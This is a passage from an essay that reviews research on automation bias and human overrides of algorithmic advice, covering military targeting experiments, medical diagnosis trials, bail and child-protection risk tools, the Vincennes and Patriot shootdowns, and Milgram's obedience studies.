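In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of who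 was right. Participants never found out whether their answers were correct.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 Americans online |
|---|---|---|
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

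The online group did worse than chance. Random advice can cause this because participants were usually right initially, so most of the robot's disagreements were mistakes. The robot's agreement was equally uninformative, but it raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. They had seen the image for under a second and remembered it only faintly. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believed that had good reason to switch. Those who switched had also been less sure of their first answer than those who stood firm. Their mistake was to think so highly of the robot when they had no evidence about its accuracy.

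Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, which suggests that they trusted its ability and weren't just obeying it. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than a projected one. Online, participants reversed 65% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed by text, and 68% when a talking humanoid disagreed.

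Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which is mildly reassuring for a system that recommends strikes. The researchers stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. An operator who can look at the image again, or ask for another, should be harder to sway than someone relying on memory.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

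Kahn and colleagues gave people a task that they could check for themselves. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The first five of these ten were easier because the features were only partly obscured. The participant gave an answer, received advice from what was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task in the high-confidence condition, and as still being tested and trained in the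 low-confidence condition. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
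| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The last row excludes those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By that measure, cadets switched to wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public more than one time in six. Even these rates probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and could not switch to it.

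The paper treats the 44.4% and 45.1% as algorithm aversion and concludes that it was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion doesn't seem justified, because the totals don't match the paper's description of counting only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. Leaving out the rounds in which the AI agreed should have made the total much smaller. So the 229 "rejections" must include many rounds in which cadets were right the first time and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them.

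The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. The cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well here, they were already correct in about 199 of those 258 rounds before they saw the advice, and they rejected a correction in only about 30 of the 229. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the real rounds were harder than the practice ones, but the true number must be well below 229.

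Even someone who does reject a correction may simply be confident in their own answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. To show aversion to algorithms in particular, people would have to reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a person. There was little sign of this. Cadets switched 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst, and the public switched 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. (The paper's summary tables put overall switching about twice as high, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the levels.)

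The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time in the high-confidence condition and 4.6% in the low-confidence one, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both, 11.7% and 11.4%. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser would be a good habit in real life, but it couldn't help the cadets here because the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both conditions.

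The West Point cadets' lower rate of automation bias could reflect their military training or the date of their survey. Members of the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between, ChatGPT made it common knowledge that an AI can be fluent and wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of AI and that the average person's understanding has probably not changed much. They could be right, but no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects, because no civilians and cadets were surveyed in the same year. A new survey of civilians would help to settle the question.

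The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer. This is a large gap for a case like Minab, where part of the problem was a missing warning.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The 702 civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the same aircraft task in every country. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount.

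The results formed the curve they predicted. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little to lose by taking advice. The curve alone also can't show who was too trusting. The people with the least background in AI switched more often than the experts, yet Horowitz and Kahn describe the first group as averse to AI and the experts as well balanced. Their accuracy results are better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, those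 with more background in AI were better at telling when to switch, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### Doctors with wrong advice and doctors with good advice

Professionals with years of training in a task can also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but the result shows that radiologists can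 follow wrong suggestions after seeing only ten correct ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

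The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other cases, the drop on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than none. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if Lyell and Coiera are right, doctors may be less likely to notice those that remain.

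Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, of the 50 physicians who took part, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This looks like algorithm aversion, but some of the physicians may have asked GPT-4 narrow questions and never seen its full diagnosis.

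Some experiments found help and harm in the same group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, published in 2026, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using an AI. Accuracy rose for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups said that the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they noticed its influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was good. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely and wrong support pushed accuracy below what it was without AI. (The tenfold figure must refer to odds, unless the professionals were almost always wrong on their own.)

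*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of this evidence comes from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. They did little better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely, but the result would be the same if doctors had ignored good assessments.

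### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement about which error is more common comes from whether people compare the number of errors or the error rates. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 940 are right. An operator follows 65% of the wrong ones, like the students in the flight simulator, and rejects 5% of the right ones. She therefore follows 39 wrong recommendations and rejects 47 right ones. Rejecting good advice is her more common mistake, even though she is far more likely to make a mistake when the recommendation is wrong.

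If the same operator took part in an experiment where half of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would follow 325 wrong ones and reject only 25 right ones. She would seem to have severe automation bias, even though her habits hadn't changed. Researchers plant many errors because they would otherwise need a huge number of trials to observe any mistakes. Their results are useful for estimating how someone responds to a wrong recommendation, but not for predicting how many wrong recommendations people will follow at work.

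The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. In the drone simulation, participants could not check the robot's answer, and they gave in about 60% of the time or more. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide, and they switched to wrong advice much less often. The students in the flight simulator could check their gauges, but they were busy with the joystick. Effort matters in office work too. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

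Past experience with the system also matters. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, whereas the cadets had never seen the adviser and knew only how much it had been tested. A commander who has used Maven for months is more like the radiologists, so the cadets' low error rate may not reliably predict how they would behave after a year with a reliable system.

### Which remedies have worked?

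Skitka tested several remedies in another flight-simulator experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. All of them had the aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The average number of wrong instructions that they followed depended on their training:

- Students who heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six.
- Students who heard that they *must* check them followed 3.31, which was not reliably different.
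- Students who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

No intervention reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made no difference to either type of error, and neither did adding a second crew member, although both people were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, but a second officer in an operations centre would probably have other work too.

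Only teaching students about the specific errors reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, and they still followed 43% of them. The experiment did not count how often students rejected correct instructions, so the training may have made them more suspicious of everything instead of better at spotting errors. Whether that would matter depends on how bad a wrong strike (W) is relative to a missed target (M). If training had the same effect on an operator who received 60 wrong recommendations in 1,000, she would follow about 12 fewer of them. If a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a missed target, the training is worthwhile unless she also rejects about 250 more correct recommendations. If the two mistakes are equally bad, rejecting 13 more correct recommendations would outweigh the benefit.

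Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so an operator who sincerely reports having checked may not have done so.

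*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A wrong answer can be more persuasive when it comes with a plausible reason.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But neither is enough by itself. Holbrook's participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave in when it disagreed. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. All the doctors had taken an AI course, which may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

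The record in other fields is similar. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded in 2017 that the remedies tested by then, including those meant to encourage checking, had little success. It also found that correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so switching the alerts off would be a bad solution. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output influenced the quality of their decisions, so checking is worth encouraging even though it is hard to get people to do it.

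Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that the word "over-reliance" encourages the wrong remedies because it treats several problems as one bad attitude. For example, an analyst might overlook a school because she trusts the software too much, because she has forty other buildings to examine, or because the software draws her eye to the boxes it has marked. A warning about trust could help with the first problem, but the second requires more staff or fewer targets, and the third requires a different display.

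Bengio and colleagues mention another proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on an AI. In an exercise, the organisation could plant a few wrong recommendations among genuine ones and see who catches them. It would also have to count how many right recommendations each operator refused, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Feedback after each case could also train staff, since most people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to correct for an overconfident AI once they could see when it had been wrong.

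## Do operators who override a good system improve the results?

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know the right answers, but people at work rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. A judge, for example, can learn whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing him.

Bad overrides can look good when the override prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains them all. None of them commits a crime while in jail, so the judge's record looks perfect, even if 90 of them would have behaved well if released.

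*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compares judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's. Lenient and strict judges there see similar defendants, but only released defendants' behavior before trial is known. The researchers therefore started with the people whom lenient judges had released. An algorithm picked the riskiest of them to detain until it had detained as many as a stricter judge would, and the researchers compared the results with the stricter judge's own. They estimated that an algorithm could cut pretrial failures, such as missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people. But the judges had never seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study doesn't show what happens when a judge sees a recommendation and rejects it.

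### Bail judges and hiring managers

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides in 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A scoring system rated each defendant's risk of missing a hearing or facing a new arrest, and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

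A judge may release more people than the tool recommends because she doubts its predictions or because she thinks jail does more harm. To separate these motives, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed a hearing or been arrested again.

Some of those low scorers were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Cases reached the judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a 100% release rate. This suggested that 14.7% of defendants would have misbehaved if all had been released. The researchers repeated this for defendants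 below each score to estimate the tool's results at any release rate.

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen whom to release. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have misbehaved, so the judges were apparently jailing the safer people. This result is fragile because the 14.7% estimate could be off by about two points. If the true figure were 16.7%, about 20% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and they would have been the riskier group.

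The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much firmer than the estimate that 69% did worse than chance, which has a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. The researchers also conclude that 10% of judges beat the tool, but that estimate's margin of error includes zero. They have better evidence that some judges were consistently better than others, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half.

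Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied fifteen firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms could not see how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. Applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired later tended to stay longer than the lower-scoring people hired ahead of them. Length of service is an imperfect measure of a good hire.

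A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge could release a defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. In a randomly chosen half, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment tool. Because the two halves contained similar defendants, the researchers could calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the tool, but not the rates themselves. They could calculate only a range for the tool alone.

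Seeing the recommendations reduced the judge's disagreements with the tool from 30% of cases to 25%, but didn't reduce the judge's errors. Following the tool every time would have tended to produce more errors than the judge made with or without the recommendations.

Much of the conflict with the mid-Atlantic results probably arose because the Wisconsin tool was harsher than the judge. In the cases the judge decided unaided, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. If most defendants would have behaved well without bail, a harsher rule leads to more needless bail, and the trial's error rate counted this as heavily as mistaken releases. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by matching the tool to each judge's release rate. A tool can therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations if its threshold is too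 strict.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A tool can't improve results much if judges mostly decide as they would have without it.

### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the tool predicted a high enough risk of a child entering foster care, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong data, making some scores too high or too low.

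De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were clearly not following the score blindly. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory but only 57% of those marked by mistake, though that is still more than half. Among calls with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

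The workers had heard what the caller said and could look up the county's records, including the correct versions of data that the tool was misreading. They had also learned to do the job without a score. Someone who started after the tool was introduced might have spotted fewer of its mistakes.

Outcomes are known only for the calls that workers investigated, because nobody visited the families whose calls they rejected. Among investigated calls in the 11 to 15 band, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The recalculated scores may also make the workers look better than they were, because some records changed after the call. New facts from an investigation could have raised the recalculated score and made it seem that the worker had noticed an error. The researchers expected such changes to matter less than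 the fault itself.

American immigration officers reacted much less when their tool changed. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, so it recommended detention far more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and supervisors partly offset this by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. But the officers, unlike the hotline workers, may have seen the change as a new policy to follow rather than a mistake to correct.

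The best evidence that people can add something to a working tool comes from a trial in a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whom callers had reported to the county's child-protection agency. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult a risk score. The researchers then looked at hospital records, which avoid the gap in the Allegheny data because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The trial also involved about 170 workers, whereas Grimon and Mills note that the Dane County experiment tested only one judge.

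Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. The teams didn't achieve this by following the score, since they investigated no more of the highest-scoring children than teams without it. They seem to have become better at choosing when to go against it. Among children with the top score whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above average with it. (The difference has about a 7% chance of arising by luck if the tool made none.)

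The agency deliberately based the score only on the family's past records and left out the new allegation, so workers always had information that the tool lacked. When they had the tool, their notes more often mentioned who had custody, other children in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had written that they were unsure.

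Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the tool did better together than either would have alone. Their evidence is good for the comparison with workers alone, but much weaker for the comparison with the tool alone. The law didn't allow a group in which the tool decided by itself, so they simulated one. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool prevented slightly more harm than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

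### What separated good overrides from bad ones

Workers who improved on a tool had information it lacked, but so did the bail judges, most of whom made the results worse. Each judge saw a report with details that were left out of the score, such as the defendant's address and a court officer's comments. The better and worse judges overrode the tool equally often and used the information behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used the information it left out.

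The worse judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people about whom the court officer had noted a serious concern, such as a threat to a victim, though these concerns did predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became stricter with unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

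Experience made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and money. Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

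Laboratory experiments can test more directly when a human veto helps, because the researchers know the right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

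The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 worse than leaving it alone. Two of the tasks in one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

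Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so if the pattern holds, a human veto now lowers accuracy in more tasks.

Still, a person who is worse than the system on average can improve the results by intervening only when she knows something decisive, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Most of the experiments were not designed for people to intervene this way. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, usually on a question the AI had already answered in full. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, giving each part to whichever of the two was better at it. Their combined result was positive, but three are too few to rule out chance.

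### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Military crews have made fatal mistakes both by rejecting correct data and by trusting wrong data. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

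US Navy investigators compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code. After someone suggested early on that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, the crew apparently made later readings fit that idea.

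Kahn and colleagues are broadly right to treat this as a case of people rejecting a correct output, but the captain was not overruling a recommendation, because Aegis did not advise him to hold fire. The large displays also didn't show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small screen during a battle. Better discipline or a better display might have saved the airliner.

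In 2003, by contrast, the software made the errors. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and classifies them by how they fly. On March 23, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the plane for a ballistic missile.

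The British inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They received no identification signal from the aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed, and they lacked communications that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. They had also trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their decision can fairly be called automation bias, but they also had little information to check the classification against. The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as too broad.

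Patriot crews faced a base-rate problem like Stanislav Petrov's. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that there were around 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even a one-in-a-million error rate could produce several false alarms, and Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles in the whole campaign. A crew might have reasoned that what looked like a lone incoming missile was more likely to be a friendly jet, but it would have been safer to build that reasoning into the system's criteria than to expect every crew to work it out in a minute.

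### Does control belong in the design?

The management professor Michael Santoro (2026) argues in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that last-moment overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, and he would move control away from those moments. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They look at how it moves, when it appears and whether it behaves like other local traffic. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If not, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

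One objection is that combat is too unpredictable for any model. Santoro replies that if a model trained on extensive data can't handle a situation, one person with seconds to think probably can't either. He also argues that someone must decide beforehand how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer civilian deaths, because individual operators can't make that trade-off consistently. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, but would not second-guess each target.

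He is right about the trade-off. If operators weigh the harm of a wrong strike differently, whether the same building survives will depend on who is on shift. But a threshold chosen in advance can still be a bad one, as the harsh bail tool in Wisconsin shows.

His argument about the white van is weaker because it depends on what engineers could do in principle. An interpreter who knows that bicycles outside a building often mean a school can tell the commander tonight, but the next version of the software may be months away. People can also sometimes catch a system's mistake without a better model. The workers in Allegheny County caught some of the faulty scores because they had another way to see the same records.

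Santoro rejects reliance on an operator only when the operator is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Where that condition holds, the evidence mostly supports him. Angelova and colleagues estimated that if the bail judges had used only the information the tool also had, in their usual ways, even the better judges would have done slightly worse than the tool. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and the Tornado might have survived if the Patriot's designers had used narrower criteria.

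Santoro's argument is strong against a rushed veto by someone who has only the information the system shows, but it doesn't extend to every override in war. People making high-stakes decisions sometimes have time or other knowledge. The planners of the Minab strike had time to check the site against sources outside the target record. Petrov had only minutes, but he knew that an American attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles. A child's life might depend on the Colorado workers' decisions, and they did better because the agency had designed the tool to leave them something to contribute.

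His plan would make operators monitors, but monitors also miss errors. The students monitoring instruments in the flight simulator missed about 40% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Monitors also need to find out when an error has happened. The military found out quickly about the Patriot's errors because the victims were friendly aircraft, but another battery still killed Nathan White ten days later. If the system labels a school as a barracks, the strike on it could stay in the records as a success for much longer.

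In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos defends human judgment. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, he heard from radio intercepts that the enemy was closing in. His snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two of his own men. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but can't replace a soldier who has to read people's intentions at close range.

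Ramos's experience doesn't obviously support that conclusion, because a well-trained human made the decision and got it wrong. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as structured airspace, but Patriot missile systems misclassified aircraft there. His sources may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to take whatever moves for an enemy.

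## What makes people obey an authority, and is a machine obeyed in the same way?

Ramos and the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots fired because they thought they were aiming at an enemy. Other people suspect that an act is wrong but do it because someone in authority has told them to. The psychologist Stanley Milgram made the best-known attempt to measure how common this is, in experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

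*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men answered an advertisement for a study of memory and received $4.50 for turning up. Each drew lots with a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram, and the draw was rigged so that the volunteer was always the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, had the learner strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

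The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. He tested the learner's memory of word pairs and gave a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The learner was acting and received no shocks. He made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter said to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

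Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure predicted that about 1% of people would go to the end, but 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. Few did so calmly. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Of the 14 who refused to go to the end, five stopped as soon as they heard the pounding and another four stopped after one more shock.

### When more people refused

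Milgram ran 23 versions in all. In what became the standard one, the teacher could hear the learner through the wall. As Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, recounts, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and was screaming by 285. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compiled the results of all the versions, including these:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
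|---|---|
| Standard: learner heard from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher forces the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
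| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Small differences between these numbers mean little. Milgram ran one script twice at Yale with different actors, and 26 of 40 people went to the end the first time but only 20 the second. When he moved the experiment to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 went to the end, about the same as with the second set of actors, although textbooks often mention this as a fall in obedience. The effects of the telephone and the refusing peers are much too large to dismiss this way.

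Refusal was most complete when two experimenters of equal rank disagreed, one telling the teacher to stop and the other to go on. Nobody gave a shock past that point. (Haslam and colleagues list 4 of 20 for this version because they count a second part of it.) The disagreement meant that a teacher would be following somebody's instructions whatever he did, whereas with one experimenter he could stop only by defying him. A legal officer who says "stop" in front of the commander might free a junior operator in the same way, if the operator hears it.

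Peers who refused were almost as effective at getting participants to stop. Two actors posing as fellow teachers quit partway through, and 36 of the 40 real participants then quit too. They had learned that they could stop and that nothing terrible happened to those who did. Captain Levi may have had a similar effect on his company at Jaljulia when he encouraged them to disobey the curfew order.

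The results on distance are more worrying for people who work at a screen. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* lists 100% obedience for a pilot study in which the teacher heard nothing from the learner. Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* describes a later virtual-reality version in which people who communicated with a computer-generated learner only by text complied more than those who could see and hear her. An operator viewing a building from above usually has even less contact with the people inside.

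An operator can also contribute to harm without pressing the switch. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the participant only read out the memory test while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Participants excused themselves by saying that the person at the switch was responsible. Analysts who build target lists are in a similar position. So was the Israeli intelligence officer who withheld information about a building in 2003, which makes his refusal more unusual than it may look.

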